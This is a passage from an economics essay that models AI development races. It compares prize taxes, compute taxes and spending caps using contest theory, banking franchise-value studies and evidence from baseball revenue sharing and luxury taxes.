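The case for the prize tax so far assumes that shortcuts have a downside for the developer whether or not it wins. Suppose instead that the only downside of skipping safety work is the risk of a disaster that would lose it the prize. A prize tax then reduces both what the developer could gain from a shortcut and what it could lose in a disaster, so it becomes no more careful.

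The objection applies to the model that most later work on AI safety races builds on, including Bova and colleagues' model of the windfall pledge. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. As in Bova and colleagues' model, the fastest team wins, and its level of safety, s, is its chance of avoiding a disaster. In this model, a team's speed is its capability minus its safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

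Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the chance of ruining its own victory. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so the probability of disaster is

**1 − μ/(en)**

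With three teams and μ = 1, this is 67 percent if enmity (e) is 1 and 33 percent if e is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

A prize tax narrows the same gap, but it does so by making the winner worse off, where trust makes the losers better off. If the tax takes a fraction τ of the gap, the winner keeps 1−τe, and the level of safety becomes

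s = μ(1−τe) / (n(1−τ)e)

When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the tax rate cancels out and the probability of disaster stays at 67 percent. When e is 0.8, a 50 percent tax lowers that probability from 58 to 50 percent. The tax helps only if losing a safe race is better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the example with e = 1, the probability of disaster rises from 67 to 75 percent, whether teams learn only their own capability or everyone's. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* revises this result, finding that rivals cut corners when they discover they are close but compete less when they discover they are far apart. Public compute tax returns would show developers how close their rivals are, which gives a government a reason to keep the returns confidential.

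### How much else a developer could lose

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, puts the other losses into the model explicitly. Racers choose only how many restrictions to drop, dropping them costs nothing, and the most reckless racer sets the danger for everyone. Let L be what a disaster would cost a racer besides the prize, such as its existing business or its managers' lives. If the danger rises in proportion to shortcuts, equal racers in the least risky equilibrium face

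**odds of disaster = m(n−1)V / (n²(V/n + L))**

The numerator grows with the gap between winning and losing. The bracket in the denominator is what a racer stands to lose, which is its expected winnings (V/n) plus L. In the running example, the odds are 20/(30+L). A 50 percent prize tax makes them 10/(15+L). Giving a third of the prize to the losers narrows the gap by the same amount but leaves expected winnings at 30, so the odds become 10/(30+L).

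| What a disaster costs each racer besides the prize (L) | Risk with no tax | Risk with a 50% prize tax | Risk with one third shared among the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 33% | 29% | 20% |
| 30 | 25% | 18% | 14% |
| 90 | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| 900 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The objection is strongest in the first row. There it holds against the prize tax but not against prize sharing, because under sharing the losers would also lose their payments in a disaster. In the other rows, the prize tax makes racers more careful, and the more they have to lose, the closer it comes to halving the risk. A compute tax would change none of these figures, since the racers spend nothing on their shortcuts.

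So the objection identifies a limit of prize taxes but is not a reason to prefer a compute tax. It applies in full if L consists of taxable profits and the tax also falls on those, as most business taxes do.

For most people, L is enormous if a disaster means human extinction. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, said he would stop if the chance of a bomb destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. But a large L restrains racers only if small leads don't decide the contest. If a disaster would be ten times as bad for each of two racers as winning would be good, with V at 90 and L at 900, the risk is 7 percent when m is 3 and 42 percent when m is 30. A 50 percent prize tax would lower the 42 percent risk to 27 percent.

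Polborn notes that maximum recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, and no prize tax below 100 percent removes it. If the other racers have dropped every restriction, a racer that keeps some of its own reduces its chance of winning without making the world safer. Polborn cites an argument that racers would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium available, but that may be optimistic for rivals that distrust each other.

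### What banks stand to lose

Economists who study banks have worked on the same problem for decades, under the name of franchise value. A bank's franchise value is the worth today of all the profits it can expect if it stays in business. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model a bank that can either lend prudently or gamble. The gamble pays the bank more if it succeeds, but if it fails, the regulator closes the bank and someone else bears the losses. The bank lends prudently as long as

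extra profit from gambling ≤ chance of failure × future profits lost

Suppose a prudent bank earns 10 a year and values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, so its future profits are worth 90 today. A gamble with a one-in-ten chance of bankrupting the bank then costs it an average of 9 in lost future profits, and the bank will refuse if the gamble adds only 6 to this year's expected profit. If competition halves the bank's ordinary profits, its future profits are worth only 45 and the expected loss falls to 4.5, so it takes the gamble.

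As with the labs in Gan's model, a tax on ordinary profits alone makes the bank more willing to gamble, a tax on the proceeds of the gamble alone makes it more careful, and taxing both at the same rate has no effect.

American experience fits the theory. Hellmann and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Michael Keeley, who traced the rise in bank failures during the 1980s to reforms that increased competition and so reduced franchise values. The government had also abolished its ceiling on the interest that banks could pay depositors, shortly before a crisis among savings and loan associations that cost an estimated $180 billion. This history supports the mechanism, but several rules changed at about the same time, so it can't show how large the effect of any one of them was.

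One of their findings is relevant to the proposal that developers post collateral before deploying a dangerous system. Regulators make banks hold capital so that a failed gamble costs the owners money. But capital is expensive to hold, so the requirement also lowers a bank's future profits. If a bank cares enough about the future, the second effect is stronger, and a higher capital requirement makes gambling more attractive. Requiring developers to lock up collateral for years could backfire in the same way.

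They prefer to combine capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates. The ceiling stops banks from bidding away one another's customers, so every bank that survives earns higher profits. Prize sharing has a similar effect on AI developers, because it gives the losers a future worth protecting.

Future profits probably restrain AI developers less than they restrain banks. A prudent bank keeps its business when a reckless rival fails, and may gain the rival's customers, but a careful AI developer could lose everything in a catastrophe that another developer caused.

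### When safety work needs compute too

Some safety work, such as running thousands of tests on a model, uses the same chips as research. A tax on all compute then makes caution more expensive along with speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this case. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which decides who wins, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. If it puts Xₚ into performance and Xₛ into safety, it gets

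performance: p = B·Xₚ^β

safety: s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, while α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. The odds that a developer's system causes no disaster are s to 1.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives s proportional to Xₛ^α·Xₚ^(−θβ). If a developer cuts both uses of compute by half, safety changes by a factor of 2^(θβ−α), which is above 1 only if θβ exceeds α. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute makes the race safer if and only if

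**θ > α/β**

A compute tax improves safety when systems become harder to control faster than safety work can keep up, and otherwise it reduces safety. The paper computes equilibria for many combinations of parameter values and describes this pattern as a robust observation, not a proof. People who expect powerful AI to be very hard to control thus have the best reason to support the tax. Someone who thinks safety improves readily with scale should want compute to be cheap.

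Jensen and colleagues don't consider a prize tax, but their model can include one. In their notation, d is what a developer loses in a disaster on top of the prize. Dividing the payoff by 1−τ again shows that a 50 percent prize tax has the same effect as doubling both the price of compute and d. A prize tax therefore works like a compute tax that also gives developers an extra reason to be careful.

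The table gives the risk of disaster for two equal developers when α and β are both ½ and d is half the prize. The productivity of safety work, A, is set so that the risk without a tax is 19 percent in both columns.

| Policy | Safety keeps up easily (θ = 0.5) | Safety gets much harder (θ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 19% | 19% |
| 100% tax on all compute | 21% | 18% |
| 100% tax on compute for performance only | 17% | 16% |
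| 50% prize tax | 18% | 14% |

If d were zero, the prize tax would have exactly the same effect as the tax on all compute, so it would also increase the risk in the first column. A developer that has nothing to lose but the prize, and sees safety as just another expense, spends less on safety when the prize is smaller.

Exempting safety work turns the compute tax from harmful to helpful in the first column, where it does slightly better than the prize tax. But the exemption would encourage developers to relabel their work, as a tax on research compute alone would, because much work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable.

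In the same model, a modest compute subsidy for one developer can make the race more dangerous, but a very large one brings the risk close to zero, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. This depends on developers valuing performance only for winning. If developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, Jensen and colleagues often find it safer to subsidize the less worried one, since it is more likely to cut corners under pressure.

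Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the danger of extra resources depends on how many firms are competing. The effect changes at a critical number of firms, above which achieving AGI is no longer worth it to them on average. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then work on safety as well as speed. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the two, said that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". A compute tax on a race between three or four leading developers could therefore reduce safety, though it is unclear whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number.

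### Developers that have fallen behind

A developer that is losing has the strongest reason to gamble. Suppose such a developer has a 10 percent chance of winning if it finishes its safety tests and a 30 percent chance if it skips them. If skipping them has no downside for the developer, it will skip them whether the prize is 90 or, after a 99 percent tax, 0.9, because 30 percent of any prize is more than 10 percent of it.

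In the model in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide 2002), contestants choose both how hard to work and how widely their results vary, and the best result wins. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort. When luck largely decides the winner, working harder adds little to a contestant's chances, so letting contestants gamble freely in effect makes the contest less decisive. A government that measured only compute might then see developers spending less and mistakenly conclude that the race had become safer.

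Taking risks in this model means making results more variable, which isn't harmful in itself. A laboratory does this when it bets on an untried research idea, and the public may well benefit. The danger in an AI race comes from gambles whose losses fall on other people. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) collect cases from other fields, including fund managers who take excessive risks to reach the year-end lists of top performers. In the extreme case, which bankers call gambling on resurrection, a bank close to failure bets the money it has left.

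The choice of tax matters again once shortcuts have a private cost. Suppose the developer that is behind can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent either by buying compute for 15 or by taking shortcuts with a private cost of 16. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 18, so it buys the compute. A 100 percent compute tax raises the cost of the compute to 30, so the developer takes the shortcuts instead. Under a 50 percent prize tax, the extra chance is worth only 9, so the developer does neither.

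A developer that skips the tests may also risk a disaster that would destroy its other business. If skipping them adds a 20 percent risk of this, the developer gambles when its other business is worth less than 90. A 50 percent prize tax lowers that limit to 45, so it would restrain a large company that had fallen behind in AI more readily than a start-up with no other business.

Some developers that are behind will wait instead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. A smaller prize for the first mover would presumably make waiting more attractive.

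When contestants lose nothing by gambling, Hvide proposes giving the highest prize to the most moderate result instead of the best one, which can lead them to settle on low risk and high effort. A government could similarly base the tax rate on the winner's safety record, as Naudé and Dimitri suggested for friendly and unfriendly AGI. Suppose a winner that completed its tests pays 50 percent and one that skipped them pays 100 percent. For the developer in the example, finishing the tests is then worth 10 percent of 45, or 4.5, and skipping them is worth nothing, so it finishes them even if it has no other business to lose. This would work only if inspectors could find out which tests the winner had skipped and the winner were still weak enough to tax.

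## Unequal racers and racers who drop out

Some taxes, such as a surcharge on the largest developer or a compute tax in only one country, fall more heavily on one racer than on another. These taxes change who is likely to win as well as what winning is worth. In some contests, a tax on the leader speeds up the race.

### Why an even match costs more

Suppose two developers race and a unit of effort costs 1. The leader values winning at v₁ = 120 and the follower at v₂ = 60, perhaps because the leader already has the customers to profit from a breakthrough. In a Tullock contest with m = 1, each adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly 1. If x₁ and x₂ are their efforts and X is the total, this means v₁x₂/X² = 1 for the leader and v₂x₁/X² = 1 for the follower. Solving for the two efforts and adding them gives

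**X = v₁v₂/(v₁+v₂)**

Total effort is therefore 40, and the leader contributes 26.7 of it. A 50 percent tax on the leader's prize alone makes the developers equal and reduces total effort to 30.

In the all-pay auction, the follower never spends more than 60, so the leader could spend 60, win for certain and come out 60 ahead. In equilibrium it gains exactly that on average, while the follower breaks even. The follower breaks even at every level of effort only if the leader's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60, which makes the leader's average 30. The leader gains 60 at every level only if the follower stays out half the time and otherwise spreads its effort over the same range, for an average of 15. In general, as Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, put it for two lobbyists,

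**X = v₂(v₁+v₂)/(2v₁)**

This is 45 in the example. When the tax halves the leader's prize, total effort rises to 60.

The leader's effort averages 30 with or without the tax, because it has to keep the follower at break-even and the follower's prize hasn't changed. All the extra effort comes from the follower, which now always races because the leader no longer has more to gain. A heavier tax eventually slows the race by making the leader the weaker racer, but total effort doesn't fall back to 45 until the rate reaches about 59 percent.

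A compute tax that only the leader pays works the same way, because each racer responds to the ratio of its own prize to its own cost.

| Who pays a 50% prize tax or a 100% compute tax | Total effort, Tullock contest | Total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 45 |
| Leader only | 30 | 60 |
| Follower only | 24 | 18.75 |
| Both | 20 | 22.5 |

Taxing only the follower slows the all-pay race even more than taxing both developers, because it leaves the follower with almost no hope of winning. Few governments would want to defend a tax that spares the developer with the most to gain.

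The dominance tax discussed earlier is different because it lowers the reward for pulling ahead, whichever firm does so, and therefore treats two level firms alike. The danger comes from taxing a developer that everyone already knows is ahead, as a compute tax with a threshold just below the leader's size would do.

### Taxes that stop at the border

If the two developers are in different countries, the table also shows the effect of one country taxing compute alone. If the leader's country does so, the follower's chance of winning rises from 33 to 50 percent in the Tullock contest and from 25 to 50 percent in the all-pay auction. The taxing country loses its advantage in both cases, but the race slows only in the Tullock contest.

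A follower's country could slow the race in both cases but has little reason to, because its developer's chance of winning would fall to 20 percent in the Tullock contest and 12.5 percent in the all-pay auction. Export controls impose a similar cost on a follower from outside, slowing this race while protecting the leader.

When two developers are evenly matched, a tax in only one country creates a gap between them. If both value the prize at 90, a 100 percent compute tax on one of them cuts total effort from 45 to 30 in the Tullock contest and from 90 to about 34 in the all-pay auction. The untaxed developer then wins two thirds of the time in the Tullock contest and three quarters of the time in the all-pay auction. The tax therefore slows the race more in the all-pay auction, but it also hurts the taxing country's chances more there.

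An effort tax keeps more of its effect when the country imposing it has several developers. If two of the three developers in the running example pay a 100 percent effort tax and a foreign one doesn't, total effort in the Tullock contest falls from 60 to 36. The foreign developer raises its effort only from 20 to 21.6, but its chance of winning rises from a third to 60 percent.

### Moving the prize from one racer to another

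*Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction* (Mealem and Nitzan, 2012) studies an organiser who can tax one contestant's prize and add to the other's. The organiser has to break even on average and wants as much effort as possible, so a government that wants a slower race should do the opposite of what the paper recommends.

For the all-pay auction, they prove that the organiser should make the two prizes equal. In the example, both developers would then compete for a prize of 90, and total effort would double from 45 to 90. In a Tullock contest, the organiser should narrow the gap between the prizes without closing it. With m = 1, the best prizes are about 99 for the leader and 84 for the follower, which raise total effort from 40 to 45.6.

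This differs from the earlier result for the Tullock contest, where taxing the leader reduced effort, because the money here goes into the follower's prize instead of to the treasury. A government that taxed the leading developer and promised a weaker one the proceeds if it won would therefore speed up either kind of race.

An organiser can also tilt the contest, for example by reviewing the leader's models more slowly so that its effort counts for less. In *Differential Prize Taxation and Structural Discrimination in Contests* (2012), the same economists find that adjusting the prizes raises effort more than tilting the odds when an organiser can do only one. The difference can be small. In the example, the best tilt brings total effort to 45, while adjusting the prizes brings it to 45.6.

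The two methods are far stronger together. In one example, the contestants value the prize at 100 and 2. The organiser cuts the first contestant's prize to 0.1, raises the second's to 100,002 and tilts the odds so that the second wins about once in a thousand contests. Total effort reaches 99.7, nearly all of it from the second contestant, which will almost certainly lose. An AI developer far behind its rivals might race hard for the same reason, if it expected an unlikely victory to bring world domination.

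### When a spending limit raises spending

A spending limit that applies equally to everyone can also make a race more even. Che and Gale studied campaign contributions and found that capping each lobbyist's spending can increase total spending. In the all-pay example, a limit of 29 per developer lets the follower match the leader and win half the time. Its expected winnings are half of 60, or 30, which is more than the 29 it spends, so it always races. The leader can no longer outspend it, so both spend 29, for a total of 58.

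| Limit on each developer | Total effort, Tullock contest | Total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 29 | 40 | 58 |
| 25 | 38.7 | 50 |
| 20 | 34.6 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |

In the all-pay auction, limits between 22.5 and 30 raise average total spending, and looser ones leave it unchanged. A limit can also bring in developers that would otherwise stay out. If a third developer values the prize at 57, it stays out when there is no limit, but under a limit of 18 all three developers spend 18, for a total of 54. Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could, by the same logic, bring an innovation sooner.

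Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, object that real caps are rarely rigid. For example, several American sports leagues let a team exceed the salary cap if it pays a "luxury tax" on the excess. Kaplan and Wettstein find that when both racers face the same rising cost, average outlay and the chances of winning stay the same, while effort falls. In the all-pay example, suppose developers can spend up to 20 untaxed and pay a 100 percent tax on anything above that. They still pay out 45 on average, but 10 of it goes to the treasury and 35 to racing, and the leader still wins 75 percent of the time.

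Che and Gale (2006), in a reply also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, accept this for racers with equal costs. They add that a flexible cap can still raise total costs if it burdens the stronger racer more. For example, they consider a cap on money when the stronger side relies more on money and the weaker side more on work. A limit on compute could have this effect if the leader depended on compute and the follower on talented staff.

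Their result, though, is about total cost, which includes penalties. Suppose both developers value the prize at 60, but the leader's compute costs half as much. Each also suffers a non-monetary penalty, such as damage to its reputation, equivalent to 1 for every unit of effort above 20. Total cost in the all-pay auction rises from 30 to 40, as they predict, but total effort falls from 45 to 40, which a government that cares about the speed of the race would count as a success.

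The paradox also depends on there being few contestants. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) proves that when many contestants compete and costs rise in proportion to effort, a binding cap always reduces total effort. With many contestants, each faces nearly the same competition, whereas in a two-way race the leader faces a weak rival and the follower a strong one. The few frontier developers are closer to the two-way race.

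Even there, a government that doesn't know how much each developer values winning has less reason to worry than the example suggests. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) finds that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular contest but always reduces the total expected before the developers' valuations are known. A cap of 25 raises total effort from 45 to 50 when the developers value the prize at 120 and 60, but lowers it from 120 to 50 when both value it at 120.

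The result also depends on who wins when both racers spend the maximum. Pastine and Pastine, in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that if the politician who awards the prize favours one side, tightening a binding cap always reduces expected spending. But Olszewski and Siegel cite a 2015 paper in which Szech shows that changing the rule for ties can raise spending even further. If the follower in the example won two thirds of ties, both developers would spend the maximum under a limit of 39, for a total of 78. A rigid limit can therefore raise spending in a small, unequal race. A steep tax on compute above a threshold avoids this risk as long as the tax doesn't fall mainly on the leader.

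### Which contest AI resembles

A tax on the leader can increase total effort well before a race becomes an all-pay auction. With prizes of 120 and 60, halving the leader's prize reduces total effort while m is below about 1.56 and increases it above that. At m = 1.56, a developer that spends twice as much as its rival wins about three times in four. With these prizes, the tax's effect on an AI race therefore depends on whether a developer with double the spending wins more or less often than that.

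New model releases offer some evidence about m, because each one is a small race for the best system. If developers with half the leader's research budget regularly overtook it, that would suggest that m is low. But the final prize may depend on many such rounds. If a developer spends twice as much as its rival and has a two-thirds chance of winning each round, it would win a best-of-five series 79 percent of the time, assuming the rounds are independent. That is enough for the tax to backfire, even though the lead would keep changing. If only the last round counted, the developer's chance of winning the prize would stay at two thirds.

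How long a lead lasts matters for the same reason. If followers can copy the leader's methods within months, an early lead is weak evidence of who will win. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead late in the race may grow by itself. A tax on the leader could then slow the race in its early years and speed it up near the end, when speed is most dangerous.

The number of active developers is some evidence that the AI race is closer to a Tullock contest than to an all-pay auction. Che and Gale note that in an all-pay auction with no cap on spending, where all contestants value the prize differently, only the two who value it most spend anything. At least five AI laboratories maintain large research programmes. This evidence is weak, because the trailing laboratories also earn money from customers, and each may believe that it values the prize more than its rivals do.

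A better test would be how followers react when something slows the leader. Halving the leader's prize raises the follower's effort only from 13.3 to 15 in the Tullock example, but doubles it from 15 to 30 in the all-pay auction. A government that had taxed a leading developer could judge which contest the race resembles by watching how much compute that developer's closest rival buys. Until there is such evidence, taxing all developers at the same rate is safer because it reduces effort in both contests.

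### Recklessness in an unequal race

Levelling a race can also affect safety. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and halve the price of compute for one or the other. If systems become much harder to make safe as they improve, helping the weaker developer narrows the gap and leads both to cut corners. Helping the stronger one is better, because it has room to be careful, but when the difficulty is greatest, helping neither is best. A tax on the leader also narrows the gap, so it would probably have the same drawback. If safety is easy to maintain, helping the weaker developer can be better than helping the stronger one, because a leader that pulls away puts its rival under pressure to cut corners.

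The case for taxing one racer is much stronger in Polborn's model, where the most reckless developer determines the risk for everyone. More careful developers match the most reckless one, so this risk depends only on the developer that values winning most. Suppose two developers value the prize at 120 and 60, and a disaster would cost each another 90. With m = 1, the risk in the safest equilibrium is 17 percent. Halving the prize for the developer that values it more lowers the risk to 11 percent, while taxing only the other developer has no effect. The same tax could thus lead developers to buy more compute and take fewer shortcuts.

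### When a racer leaves

So far, a tax has changed how hard developers race but not how many take part. Suppose each developer in the running example must also pay a fixed 10 to enter, for instance to assemble a research team. With three developers and m = 1, each expects to gain 10 from the race before paying this entry cost, which is just enough to cover it.

A 100 percent effort tax leaves that gain at 10, so all three developers stay in and total effort is 30. A 50 percent prize tax lowers the gain to 5, and one developer drops out. The other two then expect 11.25 each, enough to stay, and their total effort is 22.5. The two taxes would slow the race equally if no developer could leave, but here the prize tax slows it more. A prize tax of one third would now reduce total effort as much as the 100 percent effort tax.

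The third developer in the example exactly breaks even, so even a 1 percent prize tax would drive it out. If entry cost 4, all three would stay under either tax, and total effort would be 30 under both. The difference also disappears if the effort tax applies to the cost of entry. That cost then rises to 20, one developer leaves, and total effort is 22.5, the same as under the prize tax.

In an all-pay auction, equal racers use up the whole prize whenever two or more of them enter, so a developer recovers an entry cost of 10 only if no one else enters. If each developer decides at random, it enters two thirds of the time, and total effort averages 67. The effort tax halves this to 33, because a lone developer still wins 90 without much effort. The prize tax also makes entry less attractive and lowers the average to 24.

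Driving racers out is an advantage of a prize tax only if fewer racers are better, and the tax doesn't let the government choose which ones leave. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, the weaker team stays out. Tax deductions that favour incumbents would likewise push out start-ups first.

Spending limits have the opposite effect on entry. In the Tullock contest, a limit of 10 per developer raises each one's gain from 10 to 20, which makes it worthwhile for a fourth developer to pay the entry cost. Total effort is then 40 instead of 30. Lobbying is a real example. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* finds that, in American states, moderate caps on contributions increased the number of political action committees, while very strict caps reduced it. Licences or permits for a fixed total of compute would prevent new entrants from raising the total.

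### How many racers are safest

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a fragmented industry is more dangerous. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond the critical number of firms described earlier, firms race for AGI even though they can expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

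For example, suppose AGI brings a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe in which each firm would lose 100, and the winner otherwise gets 90. With three equal firms, each expects 0.8 × 30 in winnings and a loss of 0.2 × 100, so AGI is worth 4 to it. With four, each firm's expected winnings fall to 18, and AGI is worth −2 to it. In the researchers' model, the risk also grows as firms enter, so AGI's value would turn negative with fewer firms.

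A firm in this position doesn't quit, because leaving the race would not protect it. If its rivals build AGI with the same risk, it loses 20 on average whether it races or not, and racing gives it a chance at the prize. The catastrophe also cancelled out for this reason in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. UChicago Harris presents the paper as explaining why heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about.

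Whether a firm drops out still depends on its expected winnings and costs. If staying in the race costs each of the four firms 10, expected winnings of 18 justify staying. A 50 percent prize tax cuts those winnings to 9, so one firm would leave even though the danger remained.

But a prize tax could also turn AGI into a loss for firms that still gained from it. With three firms, the same tax lowers AGI's value from 4 to −8. The critical size is also the point at which extra resources start to make the race more dangerous, so if a prize tax moved an industry past it, restricting compute would become more useful for safety. The two taxes might therefore work better together than either alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't derive this result, and it would depend on how many firms the prize tax drove out.

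The researchers favour other measures in some circumstances, including mergers and a cautious public project. According to Wioletta Dziuda, governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The researchers also find that if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In the unequal contests above, by contrast, the follower sped up when a tax handicapped the leader. A public project would therefore make the race safer only if private developers responded to its caution by slowing down instead of trying to get ahead.

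Economists disagree about whether fewer racers are safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 67 percent with three, if each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. In Polborn's earlier paper, by contrast, two competitors are the worst number as long as a disaster would be at least as bad for each racer as winning would be good. With more rivals, dropping one more restriction is less likely to win a racer the race, while the harm to that racer from a catastrophe hardly changes. In the earlier example where a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good and m is 30, the risk falls from 42 percent with two racers to 39 percent with three and 21 percent with ten.

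The two results rest on different assumptions about whether safety uses resources. In Polborn's earlier model, developers can be careful without using any, whereas in the later one, they must divide scarce staff and compute between safety and speed. The later assumption fits laboratories that run safety tests on the chips they also need for research. But even in the earlier model, losing a racer doesn't cancel the benefit of a smaller prize. If a 50 percent prize tax drives out one of three developers, the risk falls from 39 to 27 percent.

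## What sports leagues, bonus taxes and laboratory contests show

In the basic model, contestants respond to a smaller prize exactly as they would to a matching rise in the cost of effort. No government has taxed an AI race, so the evidence on real contestants comes from other fields. Professional sports leagues have taxed both effort and the prize. A club's effort is mostly its payroll, and its prize is the extra revenue that winning brings. A luxury tax charges clubs for payroll above a threshold, so it is an effort tax on the biggest spenders. Revenue sharing takes part of what each club earns and divides it among the clubs, which shrinks the prize.

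### Revenue sharing in baseball

Major League Baseball cut its revenue-sharing rates in 2007. Before then, high-revenue clubs gave up about 40 cents of each extra dollar they earned locally and low-revenue clubs about 47 cents. Afterwards, every club gave up 31 cents. *Revenue Sharing and Player Salaries in Major League Baseball* (Hill and Jolly, 2017) uses this change to test a formula in which a player's pay is proportional to the share of extra revenue the club keeps, much like the formula for a prize tax in the Tullock contest. The formula predicts that pay would rise by 15 percent at high-revenue clubs, which went from keeping about 60 cents to keeping 69, and by 30 percent at low-revenue clubs, which went from about 53 cents to 69.

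Hill and Jolly compared salaries from 2003 to 2011, allowing for inflation, each player's record and experience, and each club's revenue and results. Pay rose by 19.7 percent for position players (everyone except pitchers), which is within the predicted range, and by 8.7 percent for pitchers, which is below the range and statistically weaker. All the clubs changed rates at the same time, so there was no unaffected comparison group, and anything else that changed around 2007 could have contributed.

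An earlier change in the opposite direction also fits the theory. From 1996, clubs shared part of all their local revenue, including broadcasting revenue for the first time. Solow and Krautmann, in *Leveling the Playing Field or Just Lowering Salaries?*, estimate that redistribution between 1996 and 2001 lowered salaries by about 22 percent. They base this estimate on what an extra win was worth to a club, not on a direct comparison of pay.

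Both studies measure what clubs paid for talent, not how much talent they had. The league has about the same number of places for players whatever the pay, so a smaller prize mostly meant lower pay for the same players. The baseball results therefore support the prediction that contestants offer less when the prize shrinks, but contestants may still end up with as much talent, or with as many chips if the supply of chips is fixed.

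Sharing can also make a contest more uneven. Szymanski and Kesenne (2004), in *Competitive balance and gate revenue sharing in team sports*, show that this happens under reasonable conditions when clubs share more of their ticket revenue. This is because a weak club that wins reduces a strong club's revenue, and under sharing the weak club loses its share of that revenue.

The same thing can happen in an AI race. In the earlier Tullock contest, the leader would earn 120 by winning and the follower would earn 60. If the winner must give the loser 10 percent, the leader gets 108 by winning and 6 by losing, a gap of 102. The follower gets 54 by winning and 12 by losing, a gap of only 42.

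| Share that goes to the loser | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 67% |
| 10% | 29.8 | 71% |
| 20% | 18.7 | 78% |

Sharing one third would give the follower 40 whether it won or lost, so it would stop racing. Sharing 10 percent cuts total effort by 26 percent in this unequal race, but by only 20 percent when the two are equal. *Profit-maximizing gate revenue sharing in sports leagues* (2015) has a similar result for clubs, where sharing cuts spending on talent more sharply when their local markets differ in size.

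Studies of baseball have found little sign of the tilt in practice. Solow and Krautmann found that revenue sharing had no effect on the balance between clubs. *The Invariance Proposition in Baseball* (Rockerbie, 2014) found that the 2007 cut in revenue sharing raised the value of extra wins about equally for small and large clubs and had little or no effect on balance in the next three seasons.

Under the 2003 revenue-sharing rules, a poor club received more when its revenue fell. Hill and Jolly cite research suggesting that some clubs let good players go and lived partly on the payments. The league considered this a failure and fixed part of the payments in advance from 2007. But a government that wanted a slower AI race might be pleased if trailing developers took the money and stopped trying to win.

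Sharing the prize could instead increase spending if developers care mainly about winning. Hill and Jolly describe a model in which club owners want as many wins as they can afford. In that model, revenue sharing raises total payrolls because poor clubs spend what they receive. Similarly, if an AI race had several rounds, payments to the losers of one round could fund research in the next.

### Luxury taxes

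Baseball first taxed payrolls in 1997, when it charged the five highest spenders 35 percent of their payroll above a threshold. It suspended the tax after 1999 and brought it back in 2003 with a fixed threshold and higher rates for repeat offenders. FanGraphs' *MLB's Evolving Luxury Tax* calculates that, when the threshold was $189 million, a club above it needed between $1.18 and $1.51 in new revenue to justify another dollar of payroll. It argues that this made most clubs in the largest markets more careful about spending.

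Some clubs seem to have treated the threshold as a rough limit. In September 2022, MLB Trade Rumors (2022) listed four that were less than $10 million above it. But the tax applies only to the excess, so a club that goes slightly over owes little. The San Diego Padres, less than $3 million over, owed about $800,000.

The richest clubs have since gone far beyond the luxury tax threshold. Eight clubs exceeded it in 2023 and nine in 2024, according to MLB Trade Rumors' *Nine Teams Exceeded Luxury Tax Threshold In 2024* (2024). The Los Angeles Dodgers' tax bill for 2025 was $169.4 million. That is nearly twice what the Tampa Bay Rays are spending on their whole 2026 roster, which Gonzalez and Schoenfield's *How Los Angeles Dodgers, Tampa Bay Rays spend to win* (2026) puts at about $90 million. No club had a payroll of $300 million before 2023, but Miller's *The 2026 Dodgers and Top 10 Most Expensive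 MLB Payrolls* (2026) counts 13 such payrolls since. The Dodgers' 2026 payroll, an estimated $433.1 million, is the highest ever, and the club also expects to pay more than $180 million in tax.

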